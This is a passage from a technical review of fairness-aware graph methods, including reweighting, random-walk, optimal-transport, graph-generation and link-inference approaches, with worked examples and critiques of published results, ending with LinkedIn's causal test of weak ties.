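FairAdj then adds $\beta$ to every value and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose a gradient step leaves node 3 with weights of 0.90 for node 7, 0.35 for itself and 0.05 for node 1, which add up to 1.30. Here $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = -0.125$, so the new weights are 0.775, 0.225 and 0. Node 3's average no longer includes node 1, although the two are friends. So while FairAdj can't add links, it can delete them in one direction at a time.

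### What FairAdj achieved and what it cost

Li and colleagues tested FairAdj on three friendship networks (Oklahoma97, UNC28 and a Facebook network of 786 people) and on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, where the "sensitive attribute" was again a paper's topic. On UNC28, with gender as the attribute, the results were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | AUC | Parity gap for pairs | Equal opportunity gap for pairs | Largest gap in missed links |
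|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 87.6 | 2.24 | 1.50 | 7.62 |
| FairAdj, $T_2 = 5$ | 87.0 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 2.84 |
| FairAdj, $T_2 = 20$ | 87.0 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 2.76 |
| node2vec | 87.2 | 2.75 | 1.30 | 12.56 |
| Fairwalk | 87.2 | 2.79 | 1.17 | 12.71 |

The last column shows the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of real links the model misses within groups and the share it misses across them. FairAdj lowered AUC by about 0.6 points, roughly the variation between runs. It narrowed the two gaps on real links far more than the parity gap, even though $L_{fair}$ covers all pairs.

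According to Li and colleagues, $T_2$, the number of fairness epochs, controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since more epochs move the weights further from the original graph. Changing $T_2$ had no visible effect on UNC28. UNC28 was also an easy case because gender divides the network only slightly. In Cora, by contrast, two papers on the same topic are 19.7 times as likely to be linked as two on different topics.

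Li and colleagues also compared FairAdj with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the representations and the GNN learns to make it fail. The adversarial method reached smaller parity gaps than FairAdj could, but it lost much more accuracy and its results varied more with the choice of training data. Among the highest-scored pairs, the ones a recommender would display, FairAdj's lists contained more cross-group pairs and recovered fewer real links.

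FairAdj was much less accurate in other studies. In *FairEGM* (2022), its AUC was about 0.57 on Cora and 0.68 on Citeseer. Chen and colleagues ran it without node features and got between 0.48 and 0.63 on four graphs, which is close to guessing. The loss of 0.6 points was measured on UNC28 with one particular set-up, so it is a poor guide to other networks.

### Equal averages without integration

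Because $L_{fair}$ compares averages, weights can satisfy it while leaving the most segregated people as segregated as before. In the eight-node graph, for example, the following weights obey both constraints. Node 2 has all its weight on itself. Node 1 has 64% on node 5, node 3 has 67% on node 7, and node 4 has 71% on node 6, with the rest of each node's weight on itself. The weights in group B mirror these.

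After one round of averaging, nodes 1, 3 and 4 are each at −10/3 and node 2 is still at 10, so group A's mean is zero. Group B's mean is also zero, with node 8 still at −10. The representation gap and $L_{fair}$ are both zero.

Node 2 can't get below 10 in one round under any permitted weights, because it can only average its own 10 with node 1's 12. The other three members of A have to compensate by moving past zero, and the link scores then no longer reflect the real friendships. The friendship between nodes 1 and 2 scores −33, while node 2 scores +33 with each of nodes 5, 6 and 7, to which it has no link. AUC falls from 0.75 with plain averaging to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The parity gap, measured after the scores are converted to probabilities, falls from 1.00 to 0.125.

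This example uses a single averaging step with hand-chosen weights, not a trained model. FairAdj repeatedly optimises for accuracy, which works against such weights, and its second layer would pass node 1's changed value to node 2. But the fairness loss itself does not favour a solution that affects nodes 2 and 8 over one that doesn't.

### Fairwalk and CrossWalk

Methods such as node2vec and DeepWalk use random walks instead of averaging over neighbours. They record who appears near whom on the walks and give similar representations to people who often appear close together. For these methods, reweighting means changing the probability of each step, without using a fairness loss function or a gradient.

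At each step, an ordinary walk picks any friend of the current person with equal probability. In Fairwalk, by Rahman and colleagues, the walk first picks one of the groups present among the person's friends, all with equal probability, and then a random friend from that group:

$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{1}{|Z_u| \cdot |N_z(u)|}$$

where $Z_u$ is the set of groups among $u$'s friends and $N_z(u)$ is the set of $u$'s friends who belong to $v$'s group. In the eight-node graph this changes the odds only at nodes 1 and 5. Nodes 3 and 4 already have one friend from each group, and node 2 has only one friend. Even so, the long-run share of steps that cross between the groups rises from 33% to 45%.

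Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021) objected in *CrossWalk* that Fairwalk's rule does nothing for people whose friends all belong to their own group. In a close-knit circle where only one member knows outsiders, a Fairwalk walk behaves like an ordinary random walk until it happens to reach that member. CrossWalk also steers walks inside a group towards the group's boundary.

It first measures each person's closeness to other groups. Let $m(v)$ be the share of positions in short ordinary walks from $v$ that belong to people outside $v$'s group. The new weight of the step from $v$ to $u$ is then

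$$w'_{vu} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_{vu}\,m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v} w_{vz}\,m(z)^p} \quad \text{if } u \text{ is in } v\text{'s group}$$

$$w'_{vu} = \frac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\frac{w_{vu}\,m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v^c} w_{vz}\,m(z)^p} \quad \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c$$

where $N_v$ contains $v$'s friends in the same group, $N_v^c$ those in group $c$, and $R_v$ the other groups among $v$'s friends. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how often walks cross, and $p$ sets how strongly they favour people near the edge.

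Take walks of three positions, counting the start, with $\alpha = \frac12$ and $p = 1$. Nodes 3 and 4 have $m = 0.29$ and node 2 has $m = 0.08$. From node 1, the next step goes to:

| Rule | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 (group B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fairwalk | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| CrossWalk | 6% | 22% | 22% | 50% |

With CrossWalk, walks reach the other group sooner, partly because they pass through node 2 less often. Walks still start from node 2, as they do from every node, but it appears less often in walks that start from other nodes.

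The two rules also differ when there are many groups. From a person with friends in each of five groups, including their own, a walk stays in that person's group 20% of the time under Fairwalk. Under CrossWalk it stays with probability $1-\alpha$, however many groups there are. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that if the share of a person's friends in other groups is already larger than $\alpha$, the reweighting makes crossing less likely. At $\alpha = 0.4$, walks from nodes 3 and 4 would cross less often than before. The formula also fails when $m(u)$ is zero for all of a person's friends, which happens deep inside a large group, where no short walk from any of those friends leaves the group.

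Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on Instagram users in Los Angeles (82,607 people) and London (53,902), using software to guess gender and race from profile pictures. They computed how often each combination of groups received a recommendation, and used the variance of those rates to measure bias. In their table, Fairwalk cut this variance by between 61% and 82% compared with node2vec. (Their text gives 91% for gender in London, which the table doesn't support.) Variance exaggerates the change, which is between 37% and 57% in standard deviations. Precision and recall were always lower than node2vec's, which Rahman and colleagues read as a sign that Fairwalk departs from the network's biased growth. They may be partly right, but precision and recall would also fall if Fairwalk just made more mistakes.

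Elsewhere, Fairwalk has often made little difference. On UNC28 its parity gap was no smaller than node2vec's, and on PubMed, in *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024), its equal opportunity gap was 20.2 points against 20.3. Khajehnejad and colleagues chose 40 people to start spreading a message in a Twitter network of 3,560 people split by political leaning. The message reached the groups more unequally with Fairwalk than with plain DeepWalk, and less unequally with CrossWalk, which also increased the total reach. In link prediction, CrossWalk reduced the differences in accuracy between kinds of link more than Fairwalk did, but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

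### Repair by optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, applied it to the rows of a network's adjacency matrix, each of which lists one person's links. Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per member of the network, so each sensitive group is a cloud of points. If the groups' clouds coincide, nobody can tell someone's group from their row.

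Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain the rows of the two groups, with $N_0$ and $N_1$ people. A transport plan $\gamma$ is a table whose entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is how much of person $i$'s mass goes to person $j$ in the other group. Each row of the plan adds up to $1/N_0$ and each column to $1/N_1$. The cost $M_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the two people's rows, which in an unweighted network is the number of people whom exactly one of them knows. The method finds the plan with the lowest total cost

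$$\sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} M_{ij}$$

and then moves both groups to a point in between:

$$\tilde A_0 = \pi_0 A_0 + \pi_1 N_0\,\gamma A_1, \qquad \tilde A_1 = \pi_1 A_1 + \pi_0 N_1\,\gamma^\top A_0$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the groups' shares of the population. (The published formula omits the factors $N_0$ and $N_1$, without which the other group's rows would almost vanish.)

In the eight-node graph, an optimal plan can match nodes one to one, for example by pairing node 2 with node 8, 1 with 6, 3 with 5 and 4 with 7. Node 2 was linked only to node 1, and node 8 only to node 5, so after the repair both have half a link to node 1 and half a link to node 5. This connects node 2 to group B, which reweighting its existing link could not do. However, the repaired matrix is not symmetric, because node 5's new row, which is the same as node 3's, contains no link to node 2.

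A plan with a low transport cost can still treat similar people differently. Nodes 3 and 4 have almost the same friends, so their rows differ in only two places, but the rows of their partners, nodes 5 and 7, differ in six. Laclau and colleagues therefore add a term for individual fairness, with weight $\lambda$. It penalises plans that send a person to a destination unlike those of the three people in the same group with the most similar rows.

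The plan could instead give nodes 3 and 4 each half of node 5 and half of node 7. The transport cost is the same, and both nodes now have the same destination, but the repaired rows of nodes 3, 4, 5 and 7 are all different, so the groups no longer coincide. $\lambda$ controls this trade-off. Raising it keeps similar people similar but makes the groups easier to tell apart.

Laclau and colleagues' proof doesn't support their conclusion that repairing fairness for individuals is enough to repair fairness for pairs. They define fairness for pairs as the rate of cross-group links divided by the rate of within-group links, with 1 as the ideal. They prove that this ratio is at most the corresponding ratio for individuals, which compares how often members of each group have links. But an upper limit doesn't guarantee that the ratio for pairs is high. In the eight-node graph, both groups have nine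 link ends, so the ratio for individuals is a perfect 1, while the ratio for pairs is 0.38.

Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) give a sounder argument in *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport*. If representations have the same distribution in both groups, then random within-group and cross-group pairs also have the same distribution, so any predictor that uses only the representations gives both kinds of pair the same average score. Aligning the whole distribution is therefore enough to equalise average scores, even though equalising link rates is not.

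Their method, DyadicOT, also deals with features, which can reveal the group even after someone has repaired the links. It joins each person's features $x$ to the person's row $e$, transports the two together at a cost of

$$C_{ij} = \eta\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 + (1-\eta)\,\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2$$

and moves both to the point in between. Yang and colleagues report better fairness than competing methods on two benchmark graphs.

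Transport takes a lot of computation and memory because the plan has an entry for every pair of people from different groups, and the repaired matrix has many more non-zero entries than the original. For Pokec-z, the repaired matrix has 4.6 billion possible entries.

### EDITS and the distance between groups

In the FairAdj example, the two groups have the same mean, but their values are distributed very differently. The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by measuring the average distance that values from one group must move to match those of the other. With a single feature and groups of equal size, it can be computed by sorting each group's values, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences. Group A has three nodes at −3.3 and one at 10, and group B has one at −10 and three at 3.3. Each pair differs by about 6.7, so the Wasserstein distance is about 6.7, while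 the gap between the means is 0.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, built a method on this distance. They measure attribute bias as

$$b_{attr} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W(X_m^0, X_m^1)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $X_m^0$ and $X_m^1$ are the two groups' values of feature $m$. For structural bias they apply the same formula after spreading the features through the network:

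$$R = \left(\beta_1 P + \beta_2 P^2 + \dots + \beta_H P^H\right) X, \qquad P = \alpha A_{norm} + (1-\alpha) I$$

Here $A_{norm}$ is a normalised adjacency matrix, $I$ lets people keep part of their own values, and $P^h$ spreads features over $h$ steps. The weights $\beta_h$ normally shrink with distance, so close contacts count most.

Dong and colleagues ran a simulation that shows why they use both measures. They gave 500 men and 500 women features from the same distribution, then put the men with the highest values in one close community and the women with the lowest values in another. Although the features had no bias, one round of message passing introduced it. When they instead gave the groups features from different distributions and linked everyone at random, message passing reduced the bias.

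EDITS lowers both measures together by changing the features and links before GNN training, so any model can use the result. The optimisation works with fractional link weights. A threshold then makes each link either present or absent, and only the pairs whose weights moved furthest gain or lose a link. The GNN therefore trains on a different graph from the one that EDITS optimised. Many small weight changes that together balanced someone's neighbourhood can all fall below the threshold and be discarded.

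The measures also treat each feature separately. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They always match in one group and always have opposite signs in the other. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so $b_{attr}$ is zero, yet a model can identify everyone's group by multiplying the two features.

### Balanced sampling in BeMap

BeMap, which Lin and colleagues proposed alongside their Pokec experiment, samples neighbours instead of learning weights. In each epoch it draws a sample of each person's neighbours in which both groups are equally common, and it is more likely to pick neighbours whose own neighbourhoods are balanced. If a person's neighbours all belong to one group, BeMap can only reduce their number. Over many epochs the effect is close to reweighting, since a neighbour who appears in half of the samples counts about half as much as one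 who appears in all of them.

If the sample includes the node itself, nodes 1, 3 and 4 each average their own value with that of one friend in group B and end at 0. Node 2 stays at 11. The results for one round of averaging, side by side:

| Weights | Nodes 1, 3, 4 | Node 2 | Gap between means | Wasserstein distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.6, 4, 4 | 11 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0.75 |
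| Equal means | −3.3 each | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.46 |
| Balanced sample | 0 each | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.53 |

The balanced sample has a clearly larger gap between means than the weights that equalise the means, but a smaller Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance ranks the two correctly, because six of the eight people in the balanced sample now have identical values and nobody can guess their group. Neither choice brings node 2 closer to group B, and both ruin the link predictions. The example exaggerates the damage to predictions because its only feature contains little information besides group membership, whereas a real network would have other features to use.

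### Which methods are still competitive

In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) reran FairAdj and Fairwalk on six datasets and compared them with MORAL, a newer method from Mattos and colleagues that trains a separate predictor for each combination of groups and merges their rankings. Fairwalk finished running on all six datasets. It predicted real links as precisely as MORAL on the three largest but was much less precise on the NBA and German credit data, and its rankings were somewhat less fair on every dataset. FairAdj performed about as well as MORAL on German credit but clearly worse on NBA.

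FairAdj ran out of memory on the other three datasets (the credit default data and both Pokec samples) because its fairness loss compares the scores of all pairs. Tuning $T_1$ or $T_2$ would not fix this. EDITS failed on both Pokec samples in Mattos and colleagues' own comparison. A friend recommender has to handle networks thousands of times larger than these.

The fairness measure in these tests puts FairAdj at some disadvantage, because rankings score better when they reproduce the network's existing mix of pairs, whereas FairAdj is designed to equalize scores within and across groups. Even so, of the reweighting methods that Oldenburg and colleagues reran, only Fairwalk remains practical on a large network, and it is useful mainly as a baseline that takes little compute. They did not test CrossWalk, transport repair, EDITS or BeMap, so the evidence for those still comes mostly from experiments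 by the people who proposed them.

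## Learning or generating a fairer graph

The methods so far all adjust a recorded network, but sometimes there is no usable record. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of contact tracing, which involves inferring who meets whom from people's movements. In other cases the record is badly biased or lacks many real ties. A platform may also have a good record that it can't share, because friendships and sensitive attributes are private, so it publishes an artificial network that resembles the real one. Most fairness-aware generators imitate an existing graph like this. Marey and colleagues consider this effective for privacy but too inflexible for researchers who want to choose the network's structure.

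### Graphair

FairDrop assumes that a fair graph has fewer within-group links. Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations*, argue that the right edits differ between datasets and that a fixed rule can delete most of a network. Their method, Graphair, learns the edits:

1. A GNN turns the original graph into a list of numbers $z_i$ for each person. The link between $i$ and $j$ gets the probability $\text{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$, and Graphair draws each link at random with its probability. It can therefore add links as well as delete them.
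2. Graphair draws in the same way which feature values to keep, and sets the others to zero.
3. An adversary tries to predict everyone's sensitive attribute from the new links and features.
4. Another GNN computes representations from the old graph and from the new one. A contrastive loss is low when each person's two representations resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's.

The full objective is

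$$\min_{f,g}\,\max_{k}\;\; \alpha L_{adv} + \beta L_{con} + \gamma L_{rec}$$

where $g$ is the editing model, $f$ the GNN from step 4 and $k$ the adversary. $L_{adv}$ rises towards zero as the adversary's predictions improve, $L_{con}$ is the contrastive loss, and $L_{rec}$ penalises differences between the new graph and the original.

The last two terms are necessary because Graphair could otherwise defeat the adversary by producing a useless graph. For example, it could link everyone to everyone and set all features to zero, so that nobody could tell the groups apart.

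Ling and colleagues offer two theorems in support, and neither guarantees much. The first relates the parity gap to the adversary's best score $L_{adv}^*$. As printed, it bounds the gap from below, apparently because of a wrong sign in an exponent. With the sign corrected it becomes

$$\Delta_{DP} \le 1 + \frac{n(1-e^{-M})}{n'M}\,L_{adv}^*$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $n'$ the size of the larger group and $M$ the largest possible loss on one person. Suppose the groups are equal in size, predicted probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, and the adversary can only guess. The formula then still allows a parity gap of 0.70. The second theorem says that the mutual information between the old and new graphs is at least $-L_{con}$. This is true of any two graphs, since mutual information is never negative and neither is $L_{con}$.

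The case for Graphair therefore rests on experiments. Ling and colleagues report that it balances fairness and accuracy better than many competing methods in node classification. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, compared Graphair with ordinary contrastive learning. Graphair reduced the parity gap on the German credit data from 18.8 to 4.9 points but increased it on both social networks, from 9.6 to 22.7 on NBA and from 2.4 to 5.9 on Pokec-z. Wang, Du and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they may have tuned Graphair less carefully than their own.

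### FairWire's two sources of disparity

*FairWire*, by Kose and Shen, starts from a theory of which links cause unequal predictions. It assumes a GNN that adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. For group $k$, with $n_k$ of the $N$ people, the two structural terms are

$$\alpha_1 = \left|\frac{p_k}{n_k} - \frac{c_k}{N-n_k}\right|, \qquad \alpha_2 = \left|\frac{q_k}{N-n_k} - \frac{c_k}{n_k}\right|$$

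Here $c_k$ is the number of links between group $k$ and everyone else. $p_k$ is twice the number of links inside the group, and $q_k$ is twice the number among outsiders, because each such link adds a friend at both ends. So $\alpha_1$ compares the average number of friends that members have in the group with the average number that outsiders have there, and $\alpha_2$ makes the same comparison for friends outside the group.

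In the eight-node graph, members of A have an average of 1.5 friends in A, and members of B have an average of 0.75 friends in A. Both terms are therefore 0.75. If every member of A had the feature 10 and every member of B had −10, adding up each member's friends' features would give group means of 7.5 and −7.5. The gap of 15 equals 10 × (0.75 + 0.75).

With the actual features, the gap is 17, while the theorem's upper limit is about 108. The two structural terms contribute only 18 of that limit, and the rest comes from a term for differences between individuals, which also grows with the square root of the network's size. The theorem identifies which link counts matter but gives little indication of how large the gap will be.

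Both terms are zero when links are as common within groups as random mixing would make them. Computing them for a whole network is expensive, so the regulariser, a penalty added during training, uses only $\alpha_1$ and only a batch of people at a time:

$$L_{FairWire} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\text{expected } p_k \text{ in the batch}}{n_k} - \frac{\text{expected } c_k \text{ in the batch}}{N-n_k}\right|$$

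The expected numbers come from the model's predicted link probabilities. With two groups, $\alpha_2$ is redundant because $\alpha_2$ for one group is $\alpha_1$ for the other. But with three equal groups, the penalty can be zero even if members of one group have 50% more ties than everyone else.

In the paper's tests, adding it as a penalty to an ordinary link predictor cut the parity gap for pairs from 27.0 to 4.8 points on Cora and from 27.4 to 8.6 on Citeseer, while AUC fell by 2.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. The groups were again paper topics rather than groups of people.

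### Do graph generators amplify bias?

FairWire also uses the penalty in a diffusion model that generates new graphs. During training, the model randomly adds and deletes links in a real graph until little of its structure remains, and a GNN learns to recover the original from the damaged versions. To generate a new graph, the model starts from noise and applies the GNN repeatedly. The GNN also receives each person's sensitive attribute. For a new graph, these attributes are artificial and drawn in the same proportions as the real ones, so that others can test or train fair models without seeing anyone's real attribute. The experiments did not measure whether an attacker could still learn something about the real people.

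Kose and Shen first ran an ordinary generator, GraphMaker, without the penalty. They generated ten graphs per network, trained link predictors on them and tested the predictors on real links. The table gives parity gaps for pairs in percentage points, with AUC in brackets. The Amazon Photo result for FairWire comes from the *FairWire* preprint.

| Network | Trained on real graph | Ordinary generator | FairWire |
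|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.7 (94.9) | 35.7 (87.3) | 12.9 (86.5) |
| Citeseer | 29.1 (95.8) | 37.6 (92.2) | 18.4 (91.3) |
| Amazon Photo | 32.6 (96.9) | 33.5 (94.5) | 25.3 (93.9) |
| Amazon Computer | 22.9 (96.1) | 23.6 (94.0) | – |

The ordinary generator clearly widened the gap on the two citation networks but barely changed it on the two Amazon networks, which link products that people buy together. On Cora, predictions also became much less accurate. One plausible explanation is that the generator reproduced the broad division into topics but lost the finer detail that shows which papers within a topic belong together. A predictor trained on such a graph has to rely more on the topic.

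FairWire more than reversed the amplification, with little further loss of AUC. A stronger penalty cut Citeseer's gap to 7.0 points but lowered AUC to 83.5.

None of these four networks consists of people, and the results on social networks are different. In Kose and Shen's node classification test on Pokec-n, the ordinary generator reduced the parity gap from 8.6 to 3.6 points, and FairWire reduced it to 1.9. Wang and colleagues used a different generator and also found slightly smaller parity gaps than with the real graph on NBA and both Pokec samples. When they trained by contrastive learning instead, the gap on NBA rose from 9.6 to 22.8. A generator can therefore amplify bias, but whether it does depends on the network and the task, so anyone who publishes an artificial graph would have to check for it.

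### Inferring links from behaviour

Navarro and colleagues deal with the case where nobody has recorded the links but there are many measurements for each person. Their model treats each round of measurements as random noise that starts independently at every node, then spreads along the links, so connected people have correlated values. The covariance matrix of the measurements, $C$, therefore has the same eigenvectors as the adjacency matrix $A$, so $CA = AC$.

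Many graphs satisfy this equation. The method, FairSpecTemp, looks for the one with the least total link weight that is also fair:

$$\min_A \lVert A \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat C A - A \hat C \rVert_F \le \epsilon, \qquad R(A) \le \tau^2$$

where $\hat C$ is the covariance estimated from the data, $\epsilon$ allows for sampling error and $\tau$ sets how much bias to tolerate. Everyone must also have links with a total weight of at least one, which rules out the empty graph. With $G$ groups, the bias is

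$$R(A) = \frac{1}{G^2-G}\sum_{g \ne h}\left(\bar w_{gg} - \bar w_{gh}\right)^2$$

where $\bar w_{gh}$ is the average link weight over all pairs with one person in $g$ and the other in $h$, counting unlinked pairs as zero. In the eight-node graph, $\sqrt{R}$ is 0.31, the difference between the link rates within and between the groups. A stricter version of the measure requires balance for each person separately.

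What fairness costs depends on the true graph $A^*$. If its bias is already within the limit, the usual guarantee on accuracy still holds. Otherwise the estimate has to be wrong by at least

$$\lVert \hat A - A^* \rVert_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_{min}\sqrt{G}\left(\sqrt{R(A^*)} - \tau\right)$$

where $n_{min}$ is the size of the smallest group. For the eight-node graph with $\tau = 0$, this comes to less than half a link. The true minimum is much higher: nobody can bring $R$ to zero without changing at least 3.75 links' worth of weight. The theorem is right that the error must grow with the bias of the true graph, but it can greatly understate the cost.

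A simulation with 40 nodes shows the same dependence. Navarro and colleagues varied the share of cross-group links in the true graph from 20% to 80%. At 50%, imposing fairness between groups barely reduced accuracy. Towards 20% or 80%, the fair estimates were less biased than the ordinary ones but further from the true graph.

They then tested what happens when the true graph is fair but the data are biased. They linked 100 nodes at random, without regard to group. They increased the weight of within-group links, lowered that of cross-group links, and generated a million rounds of measurements from the altered graph. As they strengthened the alteration, the ordinary method lost the most accuracy and fairness. FairSpecTemp also became less accurate but stayed less biased. Estimating the graph first and rebalancing its weights afterwards reduced bias by a similar amount but lost more accuracy.

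This is the best argument for a fairness constraint, because the constraint brings the estimate *closer* to the truth. But the argument works only because the experimenters knew the true graph was fair. The measurements came from a graph with a within-group preference, so they can't be distinguished from those a truly homophilic network would have produced. Whoever sets $\tau$ has to decide on other grounds whether the divide is real or an artifact of the measurements. Tests on real data don't yet help with this decision, since the paper's only such test inferred links between companies from share prices, with industry sectors as the groups.

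### Counterfactual graph diffusion

Wang and colleagues measure topology bias, their name for homophily in the links, with two ratios:

$$T_1 = \frac{P(A_{ij}=1 \mid S_i = S_j)}{P(A_{ij}=1 \mid S_i \ne S_j)}, \qquad T_0 = \frac{P(A_{ij}=0 \mid S_i = S_j)}{P(A_{ij}=0 \mid S_i \ne S_j)}$$

Both are 1 when links don't depend on the attribute. In the eight-node graph, $T_1$ is 2.67 and $T_0$ is 0.62.

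Their generator, FairGDiff, asks of each pair of people whether they would still be linked (or unlinked) if their attributes matched instead of differing, or the reverse:

1. Label each pair 1 if the two people share the attribute and 0 if they don't.
2. Find the pair with the most similar other features and the opposite label. If it is similar enough, give its label to the first pair.
3. Use a learned function of the new labels and the other features to predict which links would exist. This gives a counterfactual graph.
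4. Train a diffusion model on the real and the counterfactual graph together.

Wang and colleagues' claim that the new labels are free of bias can't be right if the labels are made as the paper describes. There are only two labels, so giving a pair the label of an oppositely labelled pair always flips its own, and the search decides only which pairs to flip. If same-group pairs are more often linked in the real graph, the flipped labels tend to produce a counterfactual graph that favours cross-group pairs. Any fairness in the output must come from combining two opposite biases. The comparison also assumes that the recorded features capture everything else that brings people together. Two pairs may have the same recorded features although only one of them went to the same school.

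The method reduced homophily where it was visible to begin with. $T_0$ rose from 0.930 to 0.987 on NBA and from 0.958 to 0.982 on the German data. The paper puts the share of linked pairs in NBA at about 10%, so if the generated graph is equally dense, same-group pairs went from roughly twice as likely to be linked as different-group pairs to about 12% more likely. On both Pokec samples, $T_0$ was 1.000 before and after, but this is uninformative because almost no pairs are linked in a network that large. $T_0$ would round to 1.000 even if same-group pairs were ten times as likely to be linked, so only $T_1$ can be used to detect homophily there.

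These are the results for a GCN that predicts people's labels, trained on the real graph or on generated ones:

| Dataset | Measure | Real graph | Ordinary diffusion | FairGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | Accuracy | 72.1 | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| | Parity gap | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 67.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| | Parity gap | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 67.8 | 66.7 | 66.8 |
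| | Parity gap | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Most of the lost accuracy on NBA and Pokec-z comes from using a generated graph at all, and the counterfactual step adds almost nothing to the loss. On the Pokec samples, the improvement over ordinary diffusion is less than a point, about the size of the variation between runs. With contrastive learning, accuracy on NBA fell much more, from 70.8% to 59.4%, as the parity gap fell from 9.6 to 2.9 points. But FairGDiff needed only about a two-hundredth of FairWire's computation on NBA, because it works on a compressed version of the graph.

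*FAROS* (Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues, 2025) changes some people's sensitive attribute partway through generation, then lets the generator finish without retraining it. The change is timed to balance resemblance to the original graph against independence between the links and the attribute. A formula sets how many people to switch, based on the expected numbers of within-group and cross-group links. For two groups and a fixed set of links, those numbers become equal when each person switches with a probability of one half. This is the same as assigning the attribute by coin toss, so the links become independent of the attribute because it no longer reflects people's actual groups.

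### When real ties depend on the attribute

FairWire, FairSpecTemp, FairGDiff and FAROS all treat a graph as fair if its links don't depend on the sensitive attribute. Graphair comes close to this, since links that follow the groups help its adversary predict the attribute. Many real ties do depend on the attribute, but independence is a reasonable target if the recorded dependence is an error, or if the graph will only be used to train a recommender that should ignore the attribute.

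In Pokec-z, an extreme case, 95% of links connect people in the same region, compared with about 55% under random mixing. Few people would call it unjust that Slovaks mostly befriend those who live nearby, but making links independent of region would mean replacing about 40% of them with links between people in different regions, most of whom have never met.

The eight-node graph shows how such replacements affect individuals. Suppose links 1-8 and 2-5 replace links 1-2 and 5-8. Everyone keeps the same number of ties, and five of the nine links now cross between groups, about as many as chance would produce. If a link predictor copies this new graph exactly, its parity gap for pairs falls from 0.31 to 0.02, and its AUC on the real links falls from 1.00 to 0.84. But node 2 has lost its only friend, and its representation in the model now depends on node 5, a stranger. Anyone who used the graph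 to work out how news or an infection reaches node 2 would get the wrong answer. In an epidemic, someone relying on a graph without the real divide could spread tests evenly over both groups while the disease circulated in one of them.

The loss is greatest when the attribute coincides with real communities. *Graph Guided Diffusion* (2025) tests fair generation with attributes assigned at random and with attributes that follow the network's communities. It describes the second case as harder because the generator has to mix the groups while keeping the communities recognisable. Ling and colleagues warn that balancing links can destroy the structure of a social network. In Kose and Shen's tests, an older generator called FairGen produced a version of Pokec-n on which the parity gap was zero but accuracy was 52%. They concluded that the graph wasn't informative enough for the task.

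A method would be less destructive if it removed only the dependence that remains among people who had the same chance to meet. Chetty and colleagues could separate exposure from friending bias because they knew where each friendship began. The graph methods here don't use that information. FairGDiff comes closest because it compares pairs with similar features, but it can account for a shared employer or classroom only if the data include it.

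## Adding real links to equalise access to information

A platform can also change the real network by suggesting new contacts, and several methods choose these suggestions so that information reaches different groups more equally. These methods only add links. *Structural Group Unfairness* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver, 2023) rules out deleting links because that would break up existing relationships.

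### Do new ties lead to jobs?

Ordinary network data can't show whether making contacts helps people find jobs, because ambitious and sociable people may do more of both. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, avoided this problem by using experiments in which LinkedIn had randomly assigned members to different versions of its contact recommender, People You May Know. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, some led them to form fewer, and some changed the total number of new ties.

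The first experiment, in 2015, covered over 4 million members and 19 million new ties. The second, in 2019, covered over 16 million members, who formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people messaged each other. The other was the share of their combined contacts that they had in common:

$$\text{strength}_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{D_i + D_j - M_{ij} - 2}$$

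where $M_{ij}$ is the number of mutual contacts and $D_i$ the number of contacts that $i$ has. Two people with 100 contacts each, ten of them mutual, have a strength of 10/188, or about 5%.

The main outcome was a "job transmission", which the researchers counted when a member reported working at a company at least a year after a contact did, provided the two had already been connected for at least a year. They then estimated how many weak and strong ties each version of the recommender had caused, and used only the differences between versions to estimate the effect of ties on jobs. Ambition can't explain these differences, because random assignment spreads ambitious members evenly across the versions.

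Stronger ties were associated with more job transmissions in the raw data, but the experimental estimates showed the reverse. Each additional mutual contact made a job transmission more likely up to about ten contacts, and less likely after that. When tie strength was measured by messaging, the weakest ties increased job transmissions the most. In the 2019 experiment, extra weak ties also led members to apply for more jobs, although strong ties had the larger effect in industries that use little software.

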